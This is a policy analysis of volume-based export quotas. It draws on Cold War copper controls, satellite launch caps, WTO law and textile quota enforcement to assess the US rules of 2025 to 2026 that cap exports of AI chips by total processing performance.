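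The gain was small partly because the bloc had adapted. It had moved scarce materials out of less important industries, developed substitutes and built factories for goods it used to import. The agencies still saw some danger in relaxing the controls, because the bloc could then stockpile copper and lead, which would be especially useful if it expected a war soon. The quantity limits were only one part of the controls, so their effect alone was presumably even smaller.

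### The dispute over copper wire

CoCom applied almost every kind of control to copper. It set quantity limits in August 1950 and imposed an embargo in April 1951. In 1954 the members moved bare copper wire to the watch list but kept the embargo on other basic forms of the metal. A manufacturer could therefore draw copper into wire and sell the wire to the Soviet Union without breaking the rules.

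Bloc countries imported about 115,000 tons of copper in 1956, including 85,000 tons of bare wire from CoCom members, according to a study attached to the Defense Department's *Embargo of Copper Wire* (1957). Before the change, they had imported about the same total but bought mainly basic metal, exploiting weaknesses in the controls. The embargo had changed the form of the copper they imported more than the amount. A limit on the total copper content of exports would have closed this gap, as a limit on TPP would for chips.

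British and American officials disagreed about whether the wire mattered. The study estimated that the bloc's military production and telecommunications had used 210,000 tons of copper in 1956, less than half of its own output of about 460,000 tons, so it could meet its current military needs without imports. But its total requirement was about 660,000 tons, and it had apparently drawn 35,000 tons from its strategic stockpile. Each ton of wire imported for a civilian factory therefore left another ton of copper for weapons or the stockpile.

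The Pentagon wanted CoCom to embargo copper wire again. The British government refused, and in October 1957 it offered to limit its exports of the wire to the Soviet bloc to 30,000 tons in the first six months of 1958. Its note, attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Economic Minister of the British Embassy* (1957), stressed the interests of the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland, a copper-producing territory under British rule. The price of raw copper had fallen from £437 a ton to under £200 in eighteen months. Douglas Dillon, the American official who received the note, thought the proposal implied a new principle, that more copper for Soviet consumer goods would serve Western interests.

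The new limit, equivalent to 60,000 tons a year, was probably loose. In 1955 Britain sold the bloc $28.8 million of bare copper wire and cable, or about £10.3 million at the exchange rate of the time, according to the International Cooperation Administration's *Survey of East-West Trade in 1955* (1956). Even at £200 a ton, far below the 1955 copper price, that would have bought only about 51,000 tons. British sales may have grown since 1955, but the bloc's total copper imports had not changed much.

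Britain also replaced an embargo on copper wire exports to China with a volume limit. In Hansard's *Export of Copper Wire to China*, Lord Mancroft, a government minister, told the House of Lords that officials had promised several firms favourable treatment for stated tonnages but had granted no licences, because none of the firms had reported a Chinese order. Viscount Elibank replied that under an embargo exporters at least knew where they stood. By May 1958 the government had licensed limited quantities for China.

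British licensing officers enforced this quota, but other suppliers could ignore it. Mancroft had heard rumours that Chile was willing to sell copper wire to the Soviet Union. In July 1958 the American ambassador to Chile reported Chilean fears that CoCom would free copper from controls in a way that favoured African producers (Howe, 1958, *Telegram from the Ambassador in Chile (Howe) to the Department of State*). The British had described their limit as a way to meet American concerns as far as they could, so it was as much about satisfying an ally as restricting copper sales to the Soviet Union.

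### From quotas to exceptions

CoCom's members reviewed all the lists again in 1958. In July they still disagreed about 72 items, according to the CIA's *Trade Controls Branch Monthly Report for July 1958* (1958). They eventually cut the embargo list from 181 items to 118 and dropped the separate quantitative list, List II. The Office of Technology Assessment still described List II as a category in 1979, so it may have survived on paper or come back later, but by then CoCom handled most difficult sales as exceptions to the embargo.

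To get an exception, a company applied through its own government, and every CoCom member had to agree. In March 1959, for example, Belgium requested an exception to sell cables to the Soviet Union. According to CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Proposed Belgian Export of Cables* (1959), the embargo on cables was meant to hinder an air command system, but supporters of the sale argued that these cables would only modernise railways and that an East German factory already made the same kind.

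The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That is an average of 35% a year in current dollars, and nobody had set that rate in advance. Much of the increase came from computers, whose approved sales grew from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. American companies led the world in computers, and the United States made about half of all exception requests even though its own controls were the strictest.

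In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected only 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The refusal count makes the system look more permissive than it was, because applicants also withdrew requests. In 1976 members approved requests worth $162 million, while applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, although a buyer can also cancel an order for ordinary commercial reasons.

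CoCom's case-by-case review was slow. Its rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, but a draft report by a presidential task force found that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American cases. Like other case-by-case licensing, the system also set no limit on the total volume of exports.

### Limits on satellite launches

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the US government stopped using shuttles to launch commercial satellites. American companies were just starting to sell launches on their own rockets, and they feared that China's state-owned launch company would undercut them.

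The United States had strong leverage over China because most Western communications satellites contained American parts and needed an American export licence to be shipped to a Chinese launch site. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to license three satellites on condition that China accept limits on its launch business. Under an agreement signed in January 1989, China could launch no more than nine communications satellites for international customers by the end of 1994, and had to charge prices "on a par" with those of its competitors.

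Later agreements covered launches to geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Most large communications satellites went to this orbit. The table lists the caps and approximate numbers of launches.

| Agreement | Cap on satellites | Launched before the limit ended |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1989–1994 | 9 | 5 |
| China, 1995–2001 | 15, including 4 left over from the first agreement | About 10 |
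| Russia, 1993–2000 | 9, raised to 16 in 1996 and 20 in 1999 | About 17 |
| Ukraine, 1996–2000 | 16, including 11 for Sea Launch | 1 |

The Russian totals include one satellite for Inmarsat, an international satellite operator. The 1993 agreement allowed this satellite in addition to eight others. Sea Launch, a joint venture led by the American company Boeing, launched Ukrainian rockets from a floating platform.

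These caps had no fixed percentage increase, but the agreements of the mid-1990s let them rise if the launch market grew more than the negotiators expected. The launch agreements also had price rules, because even a few very cheap launches could lower prices across the market. Under the 1993 agreement, a Russian price more than 7.5% below Western offers led to special scrutiny. The 1996 amendment widened the margin to 15%, the same threshold as in China's second agreement.

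The United States had little trouble checking the number of launches, because a large rocket launch is public, the customer and its insurers know whose satellite is on board, and American officials had already seen the licence application. Prices were harder to compare, since a contract could include insurance, financing or a discount on a later launch.

China never reached its caps, because rocket failures and American sanctions held down its launches more than the quota did. One rocket crashed near the launch site in February 1996 and killed people on the ground. The sanctions, imposed after the killings in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and later over missile exports, meant that many launches needed a presidential waiver.

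Russia's cap came much closer to binding, and the politics changed as it did. Lockheed, one of the American companies the quota was supposed to protect, had formed a venture with the maker of Russia's Proton rocket. Lockheed's successor, Lockheed Martin, earned money from every launch the venture sold and pressed for a higher limit. In early 1999 the Clinton administration withheld an increase because Russian organisations were suspected of helping Iran's missile programme, but in July it raised the cap from 16 to 20. By the end of 2000 Russia had launched about 17 satellites that counted against the cap, so the old limit would have begun to restrict sales.

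Quotas intended to protect the American launch industry had become a bargaining tool for security policy. President Clinton ended Ukraine's limits in June 2000, citing the country's record on preventing the spread of weapons. Russia's limits lapsed at the end of that year. By then Boeing and Lockheed Martin profited from foreign rockets, so the quotas had lost much of their support in the industry.

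China's agreement expired at the end of 2001, but its launch business with Western customers had already collapsed for other reasons. American investigators concluded that two satellite manufacturers had helped Chinese engineers understand rocket failures without the necessary licences, which raised concern that the same knowledge could improve Chinese missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites back to the munitions list, with stricter licensing from 1999. A launch quota could not have prevented this problem, because a single failed launch gave the manufacturers enough reason to share what they knew.

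### The ban on export quotas

Article XI of the GATT, which WTO members still apply to trade in goods, forbids governments to restrict exports through quotas, export licences or any other measures except duties, taxes or other charges. By contrast, the US Constitution bans export taxes but leaves Congress free to limit quantities. A volume limit on chips would therefore be easier to defend in an American court than at the WTO.

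Article XI has an exception for temporary export limits that relieve a critical domestic shortage of food or another essential product. A country could use this exception during a severe chip shortage, but not simply to keep chips from a rival.

Governments have also tried to restrict exports without issuing a formal order. In 1986 the Japanese government settled a dispute with the United States over cheap Japanese memory chips, agreeing to monitor export prices so that its companies would not sell below cost in the United States or elsewhere. The European Community complained to the GATT that this raised prices for European buyers. Japan replied that it was only monitoring, and that companies followed its guidance voluntarily.

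The panel in *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988) rejected this defence. It asked whether companies had enough incentive to follow the guidance and whether the system depended essentially on government action. The Japanese trade ministry had asked companies not to sell below cost, required them to report export prices, and published forecasts that pressured them to limit production. The panel concluded that the whole arrangement restricted exports and broke Article XI. It also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were an illegal restriction.

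Japan had set a price floor rather than a volume limit, and it did not invoke national security. But the reasoning would apply to an informal cap on AI chips. If officials asked a manufacturer to keep sales to one country below a certain number, and the manufacturer complied because it feared losing its licences, the lack of a written quota would not protect the arrangement.

Since 1995 the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has also forbidden members to seek or maintain voluntary export restraints, such as Japan's limit on car exports in the 1980s. The ban covers both the government that asks for a restraint and the one that agrees to it, so it could apply if Washington asked another chip-producing country to cap its own sales. However, the agreement does not apply to measures taken under other parts of the GATT, including its security exception.

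In 2010 China cut its export quota on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, by about 40%, and prices outside the country rose sharply. The United States, the European Union and Japan brought a case against China's quotas in 2012. China used another defence, arguing that it was conserving an exhaustible natural resource, which the GATT permits if a government also restricts domestic production or consumption.

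The WTO ruled against China in 2014. The panel found that the quotas were designed to serve industrial policy by securing cheaper supplies for manufacturers in China, and that they did not share the burden fairly between domestic and foreign users. China ended the quotas at the start of 2015. In April 2025 it restricted several rare earths again, this time by requiring export licences on national security grounds.

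### What a chip quota would need to rely on

A country that capped chip exports would almost certainly need the security exception in Article XXI. The exception lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, and war or "other emergency in international relations".

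The United States used this exception to defend its early Cold War controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing discriminated against it, and the GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. During the debate Britain's representative argued that each country must be the final judge of its own security.

More recent panels have given governments less freedom. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and accepted that the conflict between Russia and Ukraine had created one. The panel also held that a government had to act in good faith and could not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that the 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium responded to an emergency, because it found that global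 overcapacity was not serious enough to count as one.

A government defending a chip quota would have a better case than the United States had with steel. It could argue that computing power has military uses and that the quota limited how much a rival's armed forces could use, even though most buyers were civilian companies. This argument would probably fit the clause on indirect military supply more easily than the one on emergencies. A growth allowance would be harder to explain, since the government would have to show why a quantity that threatened its security one year was acceptable the next. It could answer that the threat depended on the gap between the two countries, which would also determine how fast the quota should rise.

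A quota that applied to only one country would need the security exception for a second reason, because the GATT generally requires members to treat each other equally when they restrict exports. Charging for access to the quota, or raising it in return for a concession on soybeans, would weaken the security claim.

Losing a WTO case carries limited practical risk. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as the United States did over steel. China began a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States still tightened them the following October.

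## American limits on AI chip volumes, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three rules that controlled AI chips by quantity. The rules set limits as fixed amounts, a rising schedule and shares of other volumes. None of them set a limit by raising a country's past imports by a set percentage each year. The table sorts these limits, most of them set in total processing performance (TPP), by the terms used for older quotas.

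| Limit | Rule | Baseline? | Growth allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | January 2025 | No, a fixed amount | No |
| 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer | January 2025 | No, a fixed amount | No |
| Quarterly limits for approved national operators | January 2025 | No, a chosen starting amount | Yes, in fixed steps |
| 50%, 25% and 7% shares for global operators | January 2025 | A moving one: the operator's own total | No |
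| 50% of American shipments of the same chip | January 2026 | A moving one: American shipments | No |
| Reported limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer | Licences under the January 2026 rule | No, a fixed amount | No |
| 12 million TPP of remote access | November 2026 | No, a fixed threshold | No |
| Licences for five more destinations | November 2026 | No quantity at all | No |

### A fixed amount for each country

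The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and it divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, each received an allowance.

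The archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets that allowance at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would add up the TPP of the chips it licensed for a country from the start of 2025, presume approval until the total reached the allowance, and then deny further applications. The allowance equaled roughly 50,000 H100s, and *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) puts their cost at about $1.25 billion.

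The allowance covered 2025 through 2027 as a single period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. BIS could raise it by up to 100% if the country's government gave the United States formal assurances. That increase would have depended on negotiation, so it was not a growth allowance.

In practice the allowance capped the flow of chips over three years, although BIS called it an "installed base", which suggests a cap on the stock. BIS planned to ignore chips exported before 2025 and to count the chips it had licensed instead of those that were running. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, complained that even a one-for-one replacement for a failed chip could count against the total.

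A limit of 50,000 H100s might have been enough for a small market, but a growing one could have reached it quickly. If a country's purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market, it would buy 9.75 times as many chips over three years as in 2025 alone (1 + 2.5 + 6.25). A country that bought more than about 5,100 H100s in 2025 would therefore reach the limit before the end of 2027.

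Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for the latest Nvidia chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts. Even if servers and cooling doubled that, 50,000 H100s would use only 70 megawatts.

### Chips that did not count against the allowance

A country could have imported much more than its allowance, because three kinds of shipment did not count towards it.

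Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer were exempt. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. But any number of firms could use the exemption. Ten companies that each used all of it for three years would have imported 807 million TPP, more than the national allowance.

Larger buyers could ask BIS to vet them as validated end users, which are data centre operators that can import chips without a licence for each order. Companies from the middle group of countries could become "national" validated end users. They had to meet strict security standards, end their reliance on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and report their inventory twice a year. In return, each company got its own limit in each country where BIS approved it.

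| Period | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The limit rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until early 2027. It grew eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, and then stayed flat. Fixed steps shrink in percentage terms as the total grows. The first increase was 50% and the last was under 19%.

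Unlike the national allowance, this was a stock cap. Chips that an operator lost, resold or retired because they had failed no longer counted toward the cap, so the operator could replace them.

According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS explained that it based these limits on clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. If the largest clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, a 12-month delay would limit an approved operator to clusters 40% the size of the leaders'.

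Officials had to forecast that growth in January 2025, and one later comparison suggests they did reasonably well. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats 280,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips as roughly equal to Colossus 2, a data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI, in March 2026. Since the H200 and H100 have the same TPP, a national operator's limit of 120,000 H100s that quarter would have allowed 43% as much total TPP as the 280,000 H200s. A fixed schedule would have tracked growth less well in 2027, because the limit stopped rising while the leaders kept building.

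Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres in most of the world. Their limits were shares of all the advanced AI computing power they owned:

- An American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States.
- No company could put more than 25% of it outside the United States and the allied countries.
- No company could put more than 7% of it in any single country outside that group.

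An operator with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's national allowance. Five such operators could have put 350,000 there. An operator whose total kept growing could have added chips in Malaysia every year without asking BIS for a higher limit.

An operator already at the 7% limit in a country would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. Harithas thought this would hurt Oracle, an American cloud company that had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. But the share limits would probably not have restricted the industry as a whole. By the estimates Harithas used, over half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and over three-quarters was in the United States and the allied countries together.

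### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that India and Luxembourg had the same allowance despite their very different populations and computing needs. It also called the rule poorly calibrated and uninformed by accurate data. Officials seem to have started from round quantities of chips. At 15,825 TPP per H100, the opening limit for national operators is exactly 40,000 chips, the national allowance is within 0.2% of 50,000, and the small-buyer exception is almost exactly 1,700. Gibson Dunn explains why officials chose the operators' limits, but the size of a training cluster doesn't indicate how many chips a whole country needs for hospitals, banks and universities.

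Fixed amounts would also have become outdated quickly. The Association reported that the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years, and it expected further doubling or tripling. Harithas calculated that the national allowance would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its later GB300s. Both quantities provide the same computing power, so the cap would have been working as intended. But a country held to a fixed amount would have fallen further behind the rest of the world each year, which may have been the purpose.

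ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticized a draft of the rule before BIS published it. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* argued that an exporter could hardly know whether its next sale would take a country over the limit, because it could not see its competitors' sales. ITIF also asked what officials would do if a country had a cap of 25,000 chips and three companies each applied to ship 10,000.

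The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to address the problem of unseen sales by publishing a running total, which it would know because exporters needed a licence for every shipment that counted toward the limits. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by BIS, includes a dashboard for the total processing performance (TPP) licensed to each country, which the agency promised to update regularly. ITIF had conceded that a central review could solve the problem, but expected it to be slow and burdensome.

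The timing of applications would probably have decided which of the three companies got the allowance, because the rule presumed approval until the allowance was full and did not divide it among sellers. The dashboard showed licences already granted, not pending applications, so an exporter could negotiate a sale for months and then find the allowance used up.

The Semiconductor Industry Association expected companies to respond by applying early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block their competitors. The purchase order that BIS required would not have prevented this, because the order could be conditional on approval and a buyer risked little by ordering too much. BIS counted chips when it licensed them, so an unused licence would still have taken up part of the allowance.

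The Association also warned that one large cloud company could take a country's entire allowance. That could happen only if the company imported under ordinary licences, because shipments to validated end users did not count towards the allowance. The big American cloud companies therefore had a strong incentive to apply for that status. The same exemption makes it harder to answer the Association's other complaint, that the system would concentrate the market in a few such companies.

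The Association also raised a more technical objection about double counting. A separate rule issued the same week presumed that most advanced silicon wafers were destined for AI chips. Manufacturers often make a wafer in one country and package and test the chips in others, and the Association feared that the same computing power would be counted in each country. In its example, chips with 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to the national totals. The Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception would have excluded some of these movements, but the Association considered it too narrow.

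Both organisations predicted that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. ITIF argued that customers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Harithas doubted that countries would switch soon, because Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and China would need most of them at home. Harithas thought countries such as India and the Gulf states were more likely to reduce their reliance on the United States gradually.

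These predictions were never tested. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The dashboard was last updated on 15 January 2025, so there are no fill rates to show which countries would have reached their limits.

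### Half of American sales

In January 2026, alongside the 25% levy, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule caps the total processing performance (TPP) of each product exported to China and Macau at half the TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.

Both totals are cumulative. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. If American customers have bought 1 million units of a chip since its launch, exporters may send up to 500,000 to China. If Americans buy another 200,000, the ceiling rises to 600,000. If they stop buying, the ceiling stays the same, whereas a quota set at half of each year's American sales would fall to zero.

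The limit for a chip rises fastest while the chip is popular in the United States and levels off as American customers move to newer models. Those newer models are too powerful to qualify, and BIS described the policy as covering only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. With no new products to replace the old ones, the combined limit should eventually stop growing.

The condition also discourages manufacturers from designing a chip for China alone, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a ceiling of zero.

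The exporter must make several other certifications to get case-by-case review:

- American customers can get all the advanced chips they order from the exporter without extra delay, and the Chinese orders do not take factory capacity from them.
- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for weapons programmes.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips over a network.
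- BIS has a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- The buyer's site is physically secure, and an independent American laboratory has checked the chips before export.

The condition on American orders also limits quantity, although it sets no number. During a shortage it could stop exports altogether, even if China had received far less than half of American sales. Like the 50% limit, it protects American buyers' lead over Chinese ones without setting a fixed limit on China's computing power.

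IAPS estimated that the 50% limit would allow about 890,000 chips, based on American sales of a little under 2 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs in the previous year. The ceiling could be higher because sales from earlier years also count. IAPS calculated that this many chips would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level.

If all 890,000 were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let India import under its national allowance over three years. The size of a limit depends heavily on the quantity officials tie it to, and half of American AI chip purchases is a large number because those purchases are enormous.

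IAPS also doubted that anyone could enforce the certifications about users. Once the chips are in China, an American exporter cannot confirm where they are or who is using them, and the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military. The exporter can verify its own American sales, so the 50% limit is much easier to check than the certifications.

### Approvals and deliveries

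Licence records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release some of them. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million.

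The approved total is very close to IAPS's estimate of the ceiling. Officials may have approved chips until they reached the 50% limit. The match may also be a coincidence, since the estimate was rough and the ceiling rises with American sales. If the estimate is right, most of the 3.4 million could not have qualified anyway.

The committee named four of the buyers. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These add up to 272,000, leaving about 607,000 for other companies.

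The rule's text contains no limit per customer, but officials reportedly imposed one of 75,000 chips. An earlier news report put it at 100,000. Alibaba was approved for exactly 75,000. Tencent was approved for twice as many, but Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), an anonymous repost of a news article, describes that approval as covering Tencent and its subsidiaries. Officials may have applied the limit to each legal entity, or they may have made an exception. If each subsidiary gets its own limit, the restriction would be weaker than the small-buyer exception in the Diffusion Rule, which counted everything a parent company owned.

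All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of businesses it believes support the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which uses the export regulations' definition of a military end user rather than the Pentagon's list. But they show that a volume limit does little to determine which customers get the chips.

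Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to start shipping by mid-February and would send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock, according to Reuters reporting in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any.

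Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in the quarter ending in October, before it stopped shipping. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, or 10% of the number approved. This is hard to reconcile with the report that 600,000 H200s, which would have been worth about $16 billion, were stuck in Hong Kong.

Buyers wanted more chips, but slow American approvals and the Chinese government's restrictions kept the quota's fill rate at 10%. A rate that low would normally mean that a quota was far too generous to restrict trade. In this case, the American limits could start to bind quickly if the Chinese government eased its restrictions.

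### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a third rule, which took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the national allowances, the small-buyer exception, the validated end-user system for data centres and a control on AI model weights. The January 2026 rule on sales to China stayed in place.

The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote access to companies from restricted countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these are Macau and 24 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has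 its headquarters there, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

BIS has not scheduled any increase in this threshold, so it will cover fewer chips with each more powerful generation. For example, it covers about 750 H100s but only 333 B200s.

A company that wants to rent computing power above the 12 million TPP threshold must apply to BIS, which reviews applications case by case and may approve far more. There is also no limit on the combined total across data centres that do not operate as one system, so a Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of several providers. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running finished models.

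Lawyers describe the threshold in slightly different ways. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to the total provided to companies from restricted countries, whereas Katten refers to the amount provided to "a" company and advises clients to track each customer group. A data centre with three Chinese customers using 5 million TPP each would need a licence only on the first reading.

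The rule also covers indirect access, so a supplier may need a licence if a non-Chinese customer of the data centre is training a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the operator will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A data centre that already provides more than the threshold has 90 days to get a licence.

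BIS also extended its licence requirement to all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might re-export them to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report those shipments monthly. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved organisations.

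The Diffusion Rule would have given each of these six countries an allowance of 790 million TPP. They now have no published limit, and officials decide each application based on factors such as the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Malaysia could end up with many more chips than the old allowance permitted, or fewer. A Malaysian company planning a data centre could once have checked a public total before signing a contract, but it now has to apply and wait, much as British exporters did in 1957.

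The rule affected some deals almost immediately. The Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on others, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Tencent's president warned that the restrictions would set back companies across China in the short term. Chinese companies that can no longer rent abroad have more reason to want the H200s that their government has been keeping out.

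## Counting shipments and catching evasion

Officials track a quota as a running balance. They start each year with the new limit, subtract shipments as they go, and refuse any more once the balance reaches zero. If the limit is 110,000 machines and they have already subtracted 104,000, an exporter who applies to ship 8,000 may ship only 6,000.

Governments also have to decide when to subtract a shipment from the quota. If they subtract it when they issue a licence, as under the AI Diffusion Rule, the total cannot exceed the limit, but unused licences tie up quota. If they subtract it when the goods cross the border, as the United States did with textiles, the count matches actual trade, but goods may already be at sea when the quota runs out.

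### Matching two sets of records

Under the WTO agreement on textiles, the exporting country administered each quota and the importing country could refuse anything above it. The exporting government issued a "visa" for each shipment, which certified where the goods came from and let American officials count them against a quota. Paper visas could be tampered with, so U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set up an electronic system. The exporting government sent the visa data directly to CBP, which released the goods only if the importer's declaration matched.

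A notice in the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal, gave the rules for Chinese textiles in 2006. For each shipment, the Chinese government had to send a visa number, the date, the product category, the quantity and its unit, and a code for the manufacturer. CBP refused entry if any of this was missing, if key details didn't match the importer's, if another shipment had already used the visa number, or if the shipment contained more than the visa stated. If it contained less, CBP counted only what had arrived against the quota.

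Goods that arrived after a quota was filled had to wait to enter. In 2004, the last year of the quotas, some exporters shipped more clothing than the limits allowed. CBP planned to keep the excess out until 1 February 2005 and then admit it in stages, starting with an amount equal to 5% of the 2004 quota, according to FreightWaves' *New trading era begins as clothing quotas expire; U.S. hedges remain*. Importers had to store the goods or send them elsewhere.

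Matching records can expose a forged visa or an overfull container, but not a false country of origin that appears in both records. The goods then count against the wrong quota, or against none.

### Finding the real factory

Transshipment means routing goods through a third country, in this case to hide where they were made. Exporters have more reason to do it as a quota fills up. By November 2003, exporters in China, India and Indonesia had used about 80% or more of their US quotas for knit shirts and blouses, according to *International Trade* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

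Inspecting clothes rarely showed whether they had been imported legally, because an illegal T-shirt looks the same as a legal one. A garment's origin was generally the country where the most important assembly took place, so officials had to ask for production records and judge whether the factory could have made the goods, which took time. In 2002 CBP selected 2,482 textile shipments for review out of more than 3 million, or about one in 1,200. It refused entry to 455 shipments, worth $20 million, in a year when the United States imported $81 billion of textiles and clothing.

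CBP also sent teams to factories abroad to compare each factory's production capacity with the exports it claimed. From 2000 to 2003 the teams visited about 1,700 factories in 22 countries and found serious problems at about half of them. Some had closed permanently, and others refused to let the teams in. CBP had picked the factories because they looked suspicious, so the rate for the whole industry was presumably much lower. GAO found no reliable estimate of total transshipment.

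The visits worked best when the local government helped. In Thailand, inspectors found that three of the five largest exporters of bed linen were transshipping, and the Thai government revoked their export rights. Hong Kong courts convicted about 500 offenders of making false claims of origin between 1997 and October 2003. In El Salvador, by contrast, officials had less power than CBP to demand a factory's records.

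GAO also found that CBP took an average of 2.3 months to approve a team's report. Until then, CBP usually did not flag factories that looked risky but had left no clear evidence, and by the time it did, shops had probably sold most of the clothes.

Penalties were often small. One company transshipped $600,000 of jeans, pleaded guilty and paid $53,000 in civil penalties. Two large civil cases took seven and ten years. CBP therefore preferred to refuse entry, which required less evidence because the importer had to prove where the goods came from. A refusal could also hurt the importer more than a fine, since shops were waiting for seasonal stock.

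### Charging goods to the right quota

If officials could prove where transshipped goods had come from, they could subtract the goods from that country's quota. This is called a charge-back. It corrects the quota count after the goods have reached the shops, and it gives the exporting government a reason to police its own companies.

In 1996 the United States charged China for more than 2 million garments that had arrived through seven other countries. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Penalizes China for Textile Shipments* (1996) put the value of the charges at $19 million and reported the first use of triple charges, which were reserved for repeat violations. The official notice, Federal Register's *New Transshipment and Misclassification Charges* (1996), lists five product categories with triple charges and eight without.

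In a later case, officials spread a triple charge equally over China's quotas for 1998, 1999 and 2000, according to the Federal Register's *New Transshipment Charges for Certain Cotton and Man-Made Fiber Textile Products* (1998). Because the full charge was three times the transshipped amount, each year's deduction equaled that amount. For one category, officials subtracted 82,122 dozen pairs in 1998, so exporters had transshipped about that many, and China lost about 246,000 dozen pairs of quota over the three years.

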